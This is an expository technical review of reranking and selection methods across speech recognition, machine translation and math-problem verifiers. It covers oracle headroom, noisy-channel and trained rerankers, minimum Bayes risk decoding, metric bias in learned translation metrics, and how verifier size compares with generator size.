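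Chow and Schwartz found the correct sentence among the first 24 candidates for 99% of 215 test sentences when they used a simple statistical grammar. When they used no grammar, the correct sentence was missing from a list of 100 candidates about 20% of the time.

Ostendorf and colleagues soon used such lists to test an acoustic model that was too slow to search with. In *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses*, a recogniser from the company BBN produced 20 candidates, and a model from Boston University rescored them. This selector did use the audio, and it scored each speech sound as a whole instead of in short slices.

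The list contained the right sentence 98% of the time, and BBN's recogniser ranked it first 71.3% of the time. Rescoring the list with the slower model's acoustic scores in place of BBN's gave 68.0%, but using both gave 79.3%, which closed 30% of the gap to 98%. More than half of that gain didn't require the slower model, because reweighting BBN's own scores gave 75.7%. Ostendorf and colleagues also seem to have tuned the weights on the same sentences they used to measure these results. On a new test set, with the weights fixed in advance and a simpler version of the slower model, the combination got 73.0% of sentences right, the same as BBN's reweighted scores alone.

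Engineers can also use better models during the search, and produce the list later or not at all. In *Is N-Best Dead?*, Nguyen, Schwartz and colleagues built a faster search that did this, and found that it reduced word errors little or not at all. They concluded that even more powerful models would still need the list.

### Learning from the recogniser's mistakes

Most recognisers of that period combined an acoustic model, which measures how well a word sequence fits the audio, with an *n-gram* language model, which estimates each word's probability from the few words before it. The language model learned from correct text, so it had no examples of the recogniser's typical mistakes. Roark, Saraclar and Collins trained a second language model on the recogniser's own candidates to correct this.

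Their selector gives a transcript w the score

v(w) = α₀ · log P(w, audio) + α₁φ₁(w) + α₂φ₂(w) + …

The first term is the recogniser's own score, which combines the acoustic and language models and is the selector's only information about the audio. Each φ counts how often a particular sequence of one, two or three words occurs in w. A sequence such as "the of" is very rare in real English, but the recogniser produced it too often, so training can give it a negative weight.

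Roark, Saraclar and Collins trained the weights much as parsing researchers did, on about 277,000 utterances from recorded telephone conversations. Their 2004 paper, *Corrective Language Modeling for Large Vocabulary ASR with the Perceptron Algorithm*, reports that this lowered the word error rate of a single-pass recogniser from 39.2% to 37.9%. Their 2006 paper, *Discriminative n-gram language modeling*, reports a further drop to 37.4% after they retrained the weights with a maximum-entropy model. The perceptron had selected about 1.4 million useful word sequences from nearly 44 million.

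The oracle error rate was 16.7% for lists of 1,000 candidates and 12.2% for lattices. The selector recovered about 8% of the headroom in the lists. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the oracle figures come from the training utterances. The recogniser's acoustic model had learned from those recordings, so its candidates were probably better for them than for new speech.

The selector did almost exactly as well with the lists as with the lattices, although the lattices contained more candidates and their oracle was 4.5 points better. The selector could only count short word sequences, so the extra candidates didn't help it. Huang's parsing experiments gave the same result for local features.

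The gain also depended on how good the recogniser already was. These are results on a separate test set:

| Recogniser | Error before | Error after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | 38.2% | 36.5% | 1.7 points |
| With a larger language model that looks at up to six words | 36.4% | 35.5% | 0.9 |
| Full system, adapted to each speaker | 28.9% | 28.0% | 0.9 |
| Full system with a more detailed acoustic model | 27.4% | 26.9% | 0.5 |

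Giving the recogniser a better language model halved the gain, presumably because the two language models then corrected some of the same mistakes. Roark and colleagues mention another likely cause for the result in the last row, which is that the selector had learned from the simpler acoustic model's candidates and the more detailed model made different errors.

In *Discriminative Syntactic Language Modeling for Speech Recognition*, Collins, Roark and Saraclar (2005) gave the selector information that no n-gram model has. They parsed each utterance's 1,000 candidates and added features from the trees, such as which verb went with which object. Counts of word sequences had lowered the error rate from 36.4% to 35.5%, and the syntactic features lowered it to 35.2%. The extra 0.3-point improvement was statistically significant, but small for the amount of parsing it required.

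### Large language models as selectors

Later selectors learned from far more text. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, tested one on a recogniser with 22 million parameters, using the harder half of LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded audiobooks. On the development recordings, the recogniser's greedy output had an error rate of 6.02%. The oracle error rate was 4.44% with 16 candidates and 3.53% with 128, so even perfect selection from the longer list would leave more than half of the errors.

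Novosad first tried eleven ways of choosing a candidate using only the recogniser's own probabilities and audio features, but none was significantly better than the greedy output. The selector that helped was RoBERTa, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the text on both sides of it. To score a candidate, the system hides each token in turn and adds up the log probabilities that RoBERTa gives to the hidden tokens. It then uses these scores as weights and returns the candidate with the smallest expected difference from the others, a *minimum Bayes risk* choice.

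On held-out recordings, reranking with RoBERTa lowered the error rate from 5.96% to 5.42%. If the headroom there was the same as on the development recordings, RoBERTa recovered about 21% of it. RoBERTa is larger than this recogniser, so it is a weak selector only in the sense that it cannot transcribe speech itself.

Novosad also found that, within each list, the rank correlation between the recogniser's score and the error rate weakened as the list grew, from an average of −0.57 with four candidates to −0.27 with 128. (It is negative because better transcripts have fewer errors.) RoBERTa's correlation weakened by only 21% over the same range. The simple formula for graded quality assumes that the correlation stays constant as lists grow, so it would have overestimated the gain from reranking longer lists with the recogniser's own scores.

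In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) tested reranking on West Frisian, which has about 400,000 speakers. A one-billion-parameter recogniser produced five candidates for each sentence. Its first choice had an error rate of 13.5%, and the oracle reached 9.6%. GPT-5.1 lowered the rate to 12.1% by choosing from the list, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B raised it to 14.7%. After fine-tuning on Frisian, Qwen3 no longer raised the error rate when selecting, but only because it kept the recogniser's first choice for 99.8% of sentences.

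A three-word n-gram model trained on the transcripts of only 3,921 recordings matched GPT-5.1's 12.1% when the recogniser used it during the search. The n-gram model had far less information about language, but it could influence which candidates the search found.

In *HyPoradise*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) reranked the five best transcripts from Whisper, a widely used recogniser, on eight English test sets. They used an ordinary language model trained on transcripts of the same kind of speech. Results ranged from gaining half of the headroom on business news to increasing errors on accented speech. The table averages seven of the sets. It leaves out the eighth because its reported oracle is worse than its baseline, which is impossible if the list includes the recogniser's first choice.

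| Selector | Candidates | Baseline error | Oracle error | Error after selection | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-sequence counts, Roark and colleagues | 1,000 | 39.2% | 16.7% (training speech) | 37.4% | about 8% |
| Counts and syntax, Collins and colleagues | 1,000 | 36.4% | 16.7% (training speech) | 35.2% | about 6% |
| Ordinary language model, Chen and colleagues | 5 | 10.4% | 7.5% | 10.2% | 9% |
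| RoBERTa, Novosad | 128 | 5.96% | about 3.5% (estimated) | 5.42% | about 21% |
| GPT-5.1, Hao and colleagues | 5 | 13.5% | 9.6% | 12.1% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B, Hao and colleagues | 5 | 13.5% | 9.6% | 14.7% | −31% |

Better language models probably explain some of the rise from 8% to 36%, but the rows also differ in language, recogniser and list length. A list of five has less headroom than a list of 1,000, so it is easier to recover a large share of it. GPT-5.1 reduced word error by fewer points than the word counts did in 2006.

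Running a large model on every candidate is also slow. *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition* (2026) describes a system that instead stores a large model's word probabilities in advance and looks them up during rescoring.

### Combining and rewriting candidates

Some systems do better than selection allows by building a transcript that isn't in the list. ROVER, which Jonathan Fiscus published in 1997, lines up the outputs of several recognisers word by word and takes a vote at each position. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke (2000) did something similar within one recogniser's lattice. They converted the lattice into a *confusion network*, a row of slots that each hold competing words with their probabilities, and took the most probable word from each slot.

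Suppose a recogniser has only three of the candidates from the earlier example, with these probabilities:

- "Set charts which resolution to high", 0.4
- "Set chart switch resolution to five", 0.3
- "Set chart switch resolution to on", 0.3

In the middle slots "chart switch" wins by 0.6 to 0.4, and in the last slot "high" wins with 0.4. The resulting sentence is correct, whereas a perfect selector would still get one word wrong because every candidate contains an error. But an unweighted vote over the full list of eight would wrongly choose "charts which", because five candidates contain it, even though the list includes the correct sentence.

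In *generative error correction*, a language model reads the candidates and writes a new transcript instead of choosing one. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-13B to do this with Whisper's lists. The model's average error rate on the seven test sets was 7.0%, compared with 7.5% for the oracle, and it beat the oracle on four of them. Correction can therefore surpass the upper bound of reranking, as claimed, though on average it did so by only half a percentage point.

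Chen and colleagues also calculated a *compositional oracle*, the lowest error rate achievable with words from the list. It averaged 2.9%, and LLaMA did not beat it on any test set, so recombining words from the list could account for the whole improvement. However, the model sometimes supplied words that were not in the list. In one example, the candidates had "xinnepec" and "xinepec" in a sentence about China's petrochemical industry, and a language model wrote "Sinopec", the name of a Chinese oil company.

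Fine-tuning or worked examples seem to help a model beat the n-best oracle. When GPT-3.5 corrected another recogniser's lists without examples, it did not beat the oracle on any of 11 test sets. With ten examples, it beat the oracle on six, all of them noisy or accented speech.

In *HyPoradise*, the model that rewrote transcripts was much more powerful than the one that chose among them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewriting. Hao and colleagues had GPT-5.1 do both jobs from the same lists of candidates. Its error rate was 12.1% when choosing and 8.9% when writing, although for writing it also saw three worked examples. For one Frisian sentence, all five candidates got the first word wrong, split a compound word in two and missed the word for "only". When choosing, GPT-5.1 kept the first candidate, although two of the others had one more word right. When writing, it produced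 the correct sentence.

GPT-5.1 might have seen the test sentences before, since much of the text came from Wikipedia. Hao and colleagues therefore recorded four speakers reading 203 sentences that were not available online. The recogniser's error rate on these was 21.1%. Perfect selection among its candidates (the oracle) would have lowered the rate to 18.0%, while GPT-5.1's rewriting lowered it to 13.8%. Memorisation can't explain why rewriting removed more than twice as many errors here as perfect selection could have.

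Rewriting does have a cost. On the public recordings, about a fifth of GPT-5.1's edits introduced an error.

### What strong recognisers leave for a selector

When a recogniser is confident, an ordinary search may return candidates that differ in only a few tokens. Novosad got more varied lists by sampling from a lattice, but a setting that favoured the likeliest paths more strongly removed about 90% of the headroom. The headroom was smallest on speech that the recogniser had trained on, where the greedy error rate was 1.09% and picking the best of four candidates would have lowered it by 0.007 percentage points.

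Novosad tried the RoBERTa selector, without retuning, in 13 combinations of recogniser, type of speech and noise level. It improved the results significantly in 11. One failure was on VoxPopuli, a set of European Parliament recordings, where no candidate was better than the greedy output for 91.5% of utterances. The other was on speech with background noise as loud as the speaker, where the candidates were too poor. The selector was most useful when the recogniser made mistakes but still produced better alternatives.

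Some of the remaining errors also cannot be detected from the text alone. A language model can reject "Set charts which resolution to high" because it is bad English. But "Set chart switch resolution to five" is good English, and only the recording shows that the speaker said "high". The same problem arises with names, numbers and other words that have plausible alternatives.

Giving the selector the audio may add nothing beyond the recogniser's own score. Novosad trained a small network to judge candidates from the recogniser's internal representation of the audio. A search for the best way to combine the network's score with those of the recogniser and RoBERTa gave the network a weight of zero.

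## What did reranking achieve in machine translation?

A sentence has many good translations, whereas a recording has one correct transcript. Translation researchers therefore had no single answer to check candidates against and relied mostly on automatic measures of quality. The apparent headroom in a list and the apparent gain from a selector both depended on these measures. Later systems also used the measures to select translations, which makes some of the reported gains hard to trust.

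For years the standard measure was *BLEU*, which compares a system's output with one or more human translations, called references. Let p₁ be the share of words in the output that also occur in a reference, p₂ the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. Then

BLEU = b · (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4)

where b is 1 unless the output is too short, in which case it is smaller. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100 and calculate it over a whole test set.

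### Hundreds of features, lists of a thousand

In the summer of 2003, a team at Johns Hopkins University spent six weeks trying to remove grammatical errors from the output of a Chinese–English system by reranking. The system had done best in the American government's 2002 and 2003 evaluations, but it still produced sentences such as "Indonesia that oppose the presence of foreign troops". The team wrote more than 450 features and used them to choose among 1,000 candidates for each of 878 test sentences. As in parsing, the selector was a weighted sum of features, and the team tuned the weights for BLEU on a separate set of sentences.

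*A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Gildea and colleagues) reports most of the results below. The last row comes from the workshop's final report, *Syntax for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Gildea and colleagues, 2004).

| What the selector uses | BLEU |
|---|---|
| The system's own features | 31.6 |
| Those plus the best syntactic feature | 32.0 |
| Those plus IBM Model 1 | 32.5 |
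| Those plus the best combination of new features | 32.9 |
| The same combination, then a minimum Bayes risk choice (explained below) | 33.2 |

The 95% confidence intervals were about 0.8 points, and Model 1 was the only single feature with a clearly significant gain. It is a very simple translation model from the early 1990s that ignores word order. For each Chinese word, it adds up the probabilities that the English words in the candidate correspond to it, then multiplies these sums together. If a candidate leaves out the translation of an important Chinese word, no English word accounts for it and the score drops. The baseline system often left out such words, so Model 1 could catch one of the stronger system's typical mistakes even though it was far too crude to translate well by itself.

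The syntactic features, which were the point of the workshop, did little. Using a parser's probability as a feature seemed to make the results worse. The parser gave the system's ungrammatical first choices a higher average log probability (−147.2) than the human translations (−154.9). Och and colleagues suggest that this was partly because machine output uses more common words. The parser had also been trained on well-formed newspaper sentences, and it would find a structure for almost anything. In a candidate with no verb, "China 14 open border cities achievements remarkable", the part-of-speech tagger labelled "achievements" as a verb. These tools were good at analysing correct sentences but had not been trained to distinguish them from garbled ones.

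Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004), in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, tried other ways of learning the weights from the same lists. In parsing, a reranker can learn to put the best tree first, but in translation, when the four references differ, it is often unclear which candidate is best. One of their methods therefore learned only to separate candidates near the top of each list from those near the bottom. Another compared two candidates only if they were at least 20 places apart and the better one's rank number was at most half the other's. The best scores were 32.8 and 32.9, about the same as the workshop's 32.9. As in parsing, the learning method mattered much less than the information in the features.

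### Why the oracle looked so good

With 1,024 candidates per sentence, the oracle reached a BLEU score of 45.3. The workshop's final system recovered only 12% of the headroom up to that score. But the oracle also scored higher than human translators, which suggests that something was wrong with the oracle.

The oracle chooses candidates by comparing them with the references, and BLEU then scores its choices against those same references. Suppose the reference is "He bought a car yesterday". The correct translation "He purchased a car yesterday" and the incorrect "He bought a car tomorrow" each share four of their five words with it, but the incorrect one scores higher because it also shares the sequence "he bought a car". In a list of a thousand candidates, some will match the reference's wording by chance, and the oracle will pick them. Och and colleagues compare this to asking people for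 a new translation while showing them the references.

They corrected for this by choosing candidates with one reference and scoring them with the other three. They repeated this for each of the four references and averaged the results. The table compares the two kinds of oracle, both scored with three references at a time.

| Translations | Same references for choosing and scoring | Different references |
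|---|---|---|
| System's first choice | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| Best of 16 | 33.2 | 29.9 |
| Best of 1,024 | 40.0 | 31.7 |
| Best of 4,096 | 41.8 | 32.0 |
| Human translators | – | 35.8 |

With 1,024 candidates, the headroom shrinks from 11.7 points to 3.4. Some of this drop occurs because one reference is a poorer guide to quality than several, but most of it is probably chance overlap. Och and colleagues estimate that a realistic limit for the workshop's system was 35.7 BLEU instead of 45.3. By that estimate, the final system recovered 39% of the headroom. A selector that really understood both languages could exceed 35.7, because it could choose better than an oracle that matches words against a single reference.

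Members of the team also compared the oracle's choices with the system's own by hand. The results were inconclusive, even though the oracle scored much higher in BLEU. In many cases the oracle's sentence seemed to have more problems, and both sentences were often so bad that it was hard to say which was better.

### A hundred thousand candidates

Hasan, Zens and Ney (2007), in *Are Very Large N-best Lists Useful for SMT?*, extracted up to 100,000 different translations per sentence from another Chinese–English system. Their selector used very large language models, Model 1 and several other scores. On the development sentences, the oracle score rose from 36.1 BLEU with one candidate to 44.4 with 10,000 and 45.3 with 100,000. The selector reached 37.7 with 10,000 candidates, and tuning it on 60,000 added only 0.1. On new test sentences, the selector beat the baseline by about half a point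 in total.

They conclude that the selector could not tell good candidates from bad ones. To test this, they added the human references to the lists, and fewer than a quarter of the references came first. But each sentence had four references, so if all four were in the same list, even a perfect selector could have ranked no more than a quarter of them first. The small gain on the test sentences is better evidence for their conclusion.

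### Reranking neural translations

Neural systems, which replaced these systems in the 2010s, take the whole source sentence into account when they choose each word. They still leave room for a selector, because they write from left to right and their own probabilities are a poor guide to quality. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) cites findings that translations get worse when the system searches harder for the most probable output, and that the most probable output is often an empty string.

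Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, reranked neural translations with two additional models. One translates in the opposite direction and estimates how probable the source sentence x is, given the candidate y. The other is a language model that estimates how natural the candidate is by itself. The selector's score is

log P(y | x) + λ[log P(x | y) + log P(y)]

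where the first term comes from the generator and λ is a weight tuned on development sentences. The part in brackets follows from Bayes' rule, because P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y)P(y) for a given source sentence. If all three models were perfect, the two parts would rank the candidates identically. In practice the models make different errors, and the language model can also learn from text that nobody has translated. Here it learned from 193 million English sentences.

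The results for German–English development sentences show that the two additional models work much better together:

| Models used to choose | BLEU, 5 candidates | BLEU, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| Generator and reverse model | 39.7 | 40.5 |
| Generator and language model | 40.0 | 40.7 |
| All three | 40.8 | 43.2 |

With 100 candidates, the reverse model adds 1.3 points, the language model adds 1.5, and the two together add 4.0. A likely reason is that a language model can give a high score to a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, while the reverse model gives a low score to a candidate from which the source would be hard to recover. Using both lets the selector give more weight to fluency with less risk of choosing a sentence that means the wrong thing.

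Reranking 50 candidates raised test scores by 3.2 points for German–English and 2.1 for English–German, but only 1.2 for Chinese–English. The additional models also took a lot of computation. Adding a second generator instead of these models gave 25.2 points for Chinese–English, compared with 25.6 from reranking, but for German–English reranking was 2.2 points ahead.

The method soon became common in the translation competition at WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. Yee and colleagues note that the top-ranked 2019 entries for English-German and English-Russian used it in both directions. *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (2020) reports using it to select every translation the team submitted. *NVIDIA NeMo Neural Machine Translation Systems for English-German and English-Russian News* (2021) describes reranking 15 candidates with λ between 0.5 and 0.7, and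 reports that several reverse models worked no better than one.

### A selector trained on the lists

Unlike the models that Yee and colleagues added, the selector in *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Auli and Ranzato, 2021) was trained specifically to rerank. It started as a language model with 270 million parameters, pretrained on 100 languages, and so was about as large as the generators. It takes the source sentence and one candidate together and outputs a score.

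For each training list, Lee and colleagues rescaled the candidates' BLEU scores so that the best was 1 and the worst 0. They converted the rescaled scores into target probabilities proportional to exp(rescaled BLEU/T), with T = 0.5, and trained the selector to reproduce them. Every good candidate gets some credit, which suits translation better than treating only one as correct. When choosing a translation, the system uses the generator's score as well as the selector's.

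The table gives BLEU scores on test data, with lists of 50 candidates. The share of headroom is for the trained selector combined with Yee and colleagues' method.

| Direction | Generator | Method of Yee and colleagues | Trained selector | Both | Oracle | Share recovered by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German–English | 27.7 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 37.4 | 42% |
| English–German | 26.6 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 35.9 | 33% |
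| Russian–English | 34.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 47.0 | 24% |
| English–Tamil | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 14% |

The oracle again chooses translations using the same reference that scores them, so a real selector could gain less than the oracle does. A selector also needs reasonable candidates, and almost none of the English–Tamil candidates were good.

The trained selector worked almost as well without the source sentence. When Lee and colleagues hid it, the score on German–English development sentences fell only from 27.6 to 27.4, compared with 24.7 for the generator alone. The generator's scores for candidate translations still carried information about the source, so the selector seems to have helped mainly by better recognizing good English.

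Human judges confirmed the gain but found it smaller than a 4.1-point rise in BLEU might suggest. They rated translations of 750 German–English sentences on a scale from 0 to 100, and Lee and colleagues counted differences of less than five points as ties. The reranked translation was better for 149 sentences, worse for 82 and tied for 519. Compared with the method of Yee and colleagues, the combined selector did better on 123 sentences and worse on 108, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

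Reranking again helped less when the generator was better. When Lee and colleagues trained the German–English generator on more data, its development score rose from 24.7 to 31.6, and the gain from the combined selector fell from 3.2 points to 2.0.

They also trained a version of the selector on a different measure, the number of edits needed to turn a translation into the reference. This version did better than the original on that measure but worse on BLEU. The difference was small, but the same effect becomes a serious problem when the selector is a quality metric.

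### Choosing the translation most like the others

*Minimum Bayes risk* (MBR) decoding picks the candidate that is most similar, on average, to the other translations the generator might have produced. If y₁, …, y_M are samples from the generator, the value of a candidate y is

U(y) = (1/M) Σ u(yⱼ, y)

where the sum runs over the samples and u(yⱼ, y) measures how good y would be if yⱼ were the reference. The system returns the candidate with the highest U. Usually the candidates and the samples are the same list, so each translation takes a turn as the reference for the others.

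Suppose the list contains three translations, and u is the share of words that match:

- A: "The court rejected the appeal"
- B: "The court dismissed the appeal"
- C: "The court rejected the complaint"

A shares four of its five words with B and four with C, while B and C share only three with each other. A's average overlap with the other two is 0.8, and B and C each average 0.7, so MBR picks A. These averages leave out each candidate's comparison with itself, which would add the same amount to all three.

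Under MBR, A's score depends on the other candidates in the list, unlike with a selector that scores each candidate separately. If C were missing, A and B would tie. In this example the selector doesn't use the source sentence, so it would pick A even if the source said the court had dismissed a complaint. It relies on the generator being right more often than wrong about each part of the sentence. If u is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, MBR becomes a majority vote. MBR extends voting to long answers, where exact matches are rare.

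MBR takes a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the list's length. For 128 candidates, MBR needs 16,384 comparisons, while a selector that judges each candidate separately needs only 128 scores. A common compromise is to use a fast selector to keep the best 32 and then apply MBR to those, which takes 1,024 comparisons.

The Johns Hopkins team tried MBR with five different measures as u. Four of the five selectors did best on the measure they used for selection. The most extreme selector, which rewarded similar grammatical trees, raised the tree-similarity score from about 1,000 to 4,478, but BLEU fell from 31.6 to 29.9.

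### Learned metrics as selectors

By 2020, researchers had better measures than BLEU. *Learned metrics* such as COMET are language models trained to predict human ratings of translations. Some compare a translation with a reference and can serve as u in MBR. Others, called *quality-estimation* models, need only the source and the translation, so they can rerank a list directly.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* compares these options on two sizes of generator and four datasets, with up to 200 candidates per sentence. Its selectors include a single quality-estimation model, a weighted sum of four such models' scores and the generator's probability, MBR, and a weighted sum followed by MBR on the best candidates. Most selectors did worse than ordinary beam search when the candidates were unrestricted random samples, but they greatly improved COMET scores when the candidates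 came from beam search or from sampling only the likelier words. For the larger generators, however, BLEU fell as the number of candidates grew.

BLEU does not reward good paraphrases, so a fall in BLEU alone does not show that the translations got worse. Human judges usually preferred the selected translations to those from beam search, but the system that scored best on a learned metric was not always the one they preferred most.

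### Metric bias

A metric used to select translations will rate its own choices highly. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether evaluating with a different metric avoids this bias. They drew 128 translations of each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and selected among them with 17 different metrics. The table shows average results over 14 language pairs. Lower is better for MetricX, which predicts the amount of error, and higher is better for the other measures. Bold marks a metric's score for its own choices.

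| Selection by | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | COMET22 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy output) | 1.58 | 82.3 | 85.2 | 26.4 |
| MetricX | **0.66** | 85.5 | 84.9 | 18.1 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 1.25 | **89.9** | 85.0 | 18.5 |
| COMET22 | 1.40 | 84.7 | **87.4** | 23.2 |
| BLEU | 1.61 | 82.2 | 85.2 | **27.1** |

Selecting translations with MetricX removed more than half of the error, as measured by MetricX itself. Scores on XCOMET-XXL, a separate learned metric, also clearly improved. A researcher who selected with MetricX and evaluated with XCOMET-XXL would have reported a success.

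Kovacs and colleagues then had people rate the translations using MQM, a method in which raters mark each error and its severity. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) describes a version in which professional translators count 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for minor punctuation. Kovacs and colleagues collected MQM ratings for 400 passages in each of six language pairs, and the same rater judged every translation of a given passage. Translations selected with a single metric were rated no better than greedy output. The researchers suggest that the metrics may favour fluent but inaccurate translations.

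The simple formula for graded quality shows why a second metric is a poor check. If a selector picks the highest of 16 scores, its own metric improves by 1.77 standard deviations, and any other measure improves by 1.77 times its correlation with that metric within the list. Suppose two learned metrics have a correlation of 0.8 with each other but only 0.5 with human judgement. Reranking with one will then raise the other by 1.42 standard deviations but human ratings by only 0.88. A second metric overstates the gain whenever it correlates with the selector's metric more strongly than human judgement does. That is likely for learned metrics, since many are similar models trained on similar ratings.

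This doesn't explain why people saw no gain at all. Part of the reason may be that greedy output is harder to beat than a random sample. However, earlier studies that Kovacs and colleagues cite found that people preferred translations selected by learned metrics to greedy ones. Those studies used other generators, and a better generator may make fewer errors that a metric can detect.

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call the problem *metric interference* and find it both in selection and in the filtering of training data. It strongly distorts scores for individual translations, even scores from related metrics that were not used in the selection. It also weakens the metrics' correlation with human judgement, so scores become less reliable where researchers use them to claim progress. The same problem probably inflates scores for the similarity method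 that Farinhas and colleagues tested on medical sentences.

### Remedies

The remedy with the best evidence is to select with many metrics together. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. A candidate ranked first by one metric and hundredth by another then loses to one ranked tenth by both, so a fault in a single metric is less likely to decide the choice. The combination that did best in the human evaluation included learned metrics, BLEU and other word-matching measures, and its selections were significantly better than greedy output. Combinations also did well on metrics they did not include. Two that contained no XCOMET or CometKiwi metrics scored higher on those metrics than selection by any single metric from outside the two families.

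Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, a method intended to make evaluation more reliable when interference is present. It changes how researchers measure the gain, but not how they select outputs.

*Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) uses the quality model during the search, combining a 7-billion-parameter translation model with a version of the same model that scores each token. As with forest reranking in parsing, the selector can then influence which candidates are generated. In the comparison, the ordinary reranker chooses from the list using XCOMET-XL, and XCOMET-XXL is one of the final measures. XCOMET-XXL tends to give higher scores to XCOMET-XL's choices, so any bias probably helps the ordinary reranker, which would make any lead for the new method more convincing.

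Recent work also evaluates reranking more carefully. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) tests it on seven language pairs from WMT's 2024 benchmark. It selects translations with one quality-estimation model, CometKiwi22, and evaluates them with five other metrics and, for English–Japanese, human ratings. The human ratings deserve the most weight because whether reranking appears to help can depend on the metric. When Kovacs and colleagues selected with CometKiwi22, XCOMET-XXL rose from 82.3 to 84.0, MetricX barely changed, from 1.58 to 1.57, and BLEU fell from 26.4 to 20.1.

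## How small can the selector be relative to the generator?

A selector with a tenth of the generator's parameters can still improve the generator's output by a few points. The size ratio matters less than how hard the generator's mistakes are to detect and whether the selector tends to make the same ones.

### Two experiments with opposite results

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and a method for training verifiers that many later systems copied. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 grade-school problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled a solution correct if it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. For each test problem, the system returned the highest-scoring of 100 new solutions. This helped about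 as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

Cobbe and colleagues varied the sizes of the generator and verifier separately and found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse. They suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly. The labels would not have prevented this, because a solution with faulty reasoning still counted as correct if it reached the right answer.

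In *TinyGSM*, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) got the opposite result. They fine-tuned three small models on 12.3 million problems with Python solutions, all written by GPT-3.5. They then trained verifiers of the same three sizes on labelled solutions to the real GSM8K training problems. The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test set, where each verifier chose among 48 candidates.

| Generator | No verifier (one answer) | 125M verifier | 350M verifier | 1.3B verifier |
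|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 63.1% | 68.9% | 67.3% | 76.1% |
| 350M | 65.9% | 68.8% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| 1.3B | 68.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 81.5% |

The smallest generator with the largest verifier reached 76.1%, while the largest generator with the smallest verifier reached 71.7%.

The results probably disagree because size made much more difference to the GPT-3 generators of Cobbe and colleagues. Their 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of test problems, and by extending the trend they estimated that reaching 80% would take 10¹⁶ parameters. That is nearly 10 points for each tenfold increase in size, so a model ten times larger would solve almost 50% more problems. In TinyGSM, a tenfold increase added only 5.1 points, or 8% more correct answers. The synthetic problems had probably taught the smallest TinyGSM model most of what the largest one learned, whereas the GPT-3 models had only 7,500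 problems to learn from and depended more on what they had learned in pretraining.

The last row of the table shows how much a small selector can help a larger generator. The 125M verifier added 3.5 points to the 1.3B generator's accuracy, the 350M verifier added 10.1 and the 1.3B verifier added 13.3. An earlier version of this generator produced a correct answer within 32 attempts on 94% of problems. If the final version's coverage was similar, the three verifiers recovered about 14%, 39% and 52% of the headroom. The two smaller verifiers started as models that were worse than the generator at solving these problems, so they were weak in both senses.

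Differences of a few points in this table may not mean much. On SVAMP, a second set of word problems, the best pair was the 350M generator with the 1.3B verifier, which scored 79.0%, compared with 75.6% for the two largest models together.

Liu and colleagues also tracked a verifier's score token by token. For one correct and one wrong solution, the score rose and fell roughly where a person's confidence would. For another correct solution, the final prediction was right but the earlier scores made little sense. The researchers suspect that the verifier relied partly on quirks of the generator's writing. If so, these quirks carried over to at least one other model, since a 350M verifier trained on a 350M generator's solutions reached 78.1% when choosing among the 1.3B generator's solutions.

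### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

*Variation in Verification* covers far more combinations. It uses GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and every model judges solutions from itself and all the others. The 4,444 problems cover mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. Each verifier writes out its reasoning and then accepts or rejects the solution.

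Most verifiers accepted most correct solutions, whichever model had written them, but they rejected a much smaller share of wrong solutions when the generator was stronger. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, which has less than half as many parameters as the verifier.

The precision formula shows how much this matters. Suppose two generators are each right 90% of the time, so the odds are 9 to 1, and a verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions from both. If it rejects 68% of one generator's wrong solutions, acceptance multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.32, or about 3, and 96% of accepted solutions are correct. If it rejects only 17% of the other's, the odds rise by a factor of 1.14 and 91% of accepted solutions are correct. The error rate among accepted solutions falls by almost two thirds in the first case and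 about an eighth in the second. Llama-3.1-8B is not right 90% of the time on these problems, but using the same accuracy for both generators isolates the effect of how detectable their errors are.

To find out why the errors differed, the researchers had a language model look for surface errors in the solutions, such as contradictory statements. Stronger generators made fewer of these errors. In the examples they examined, a strong generator might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, leaving few visible signs of the mistake.

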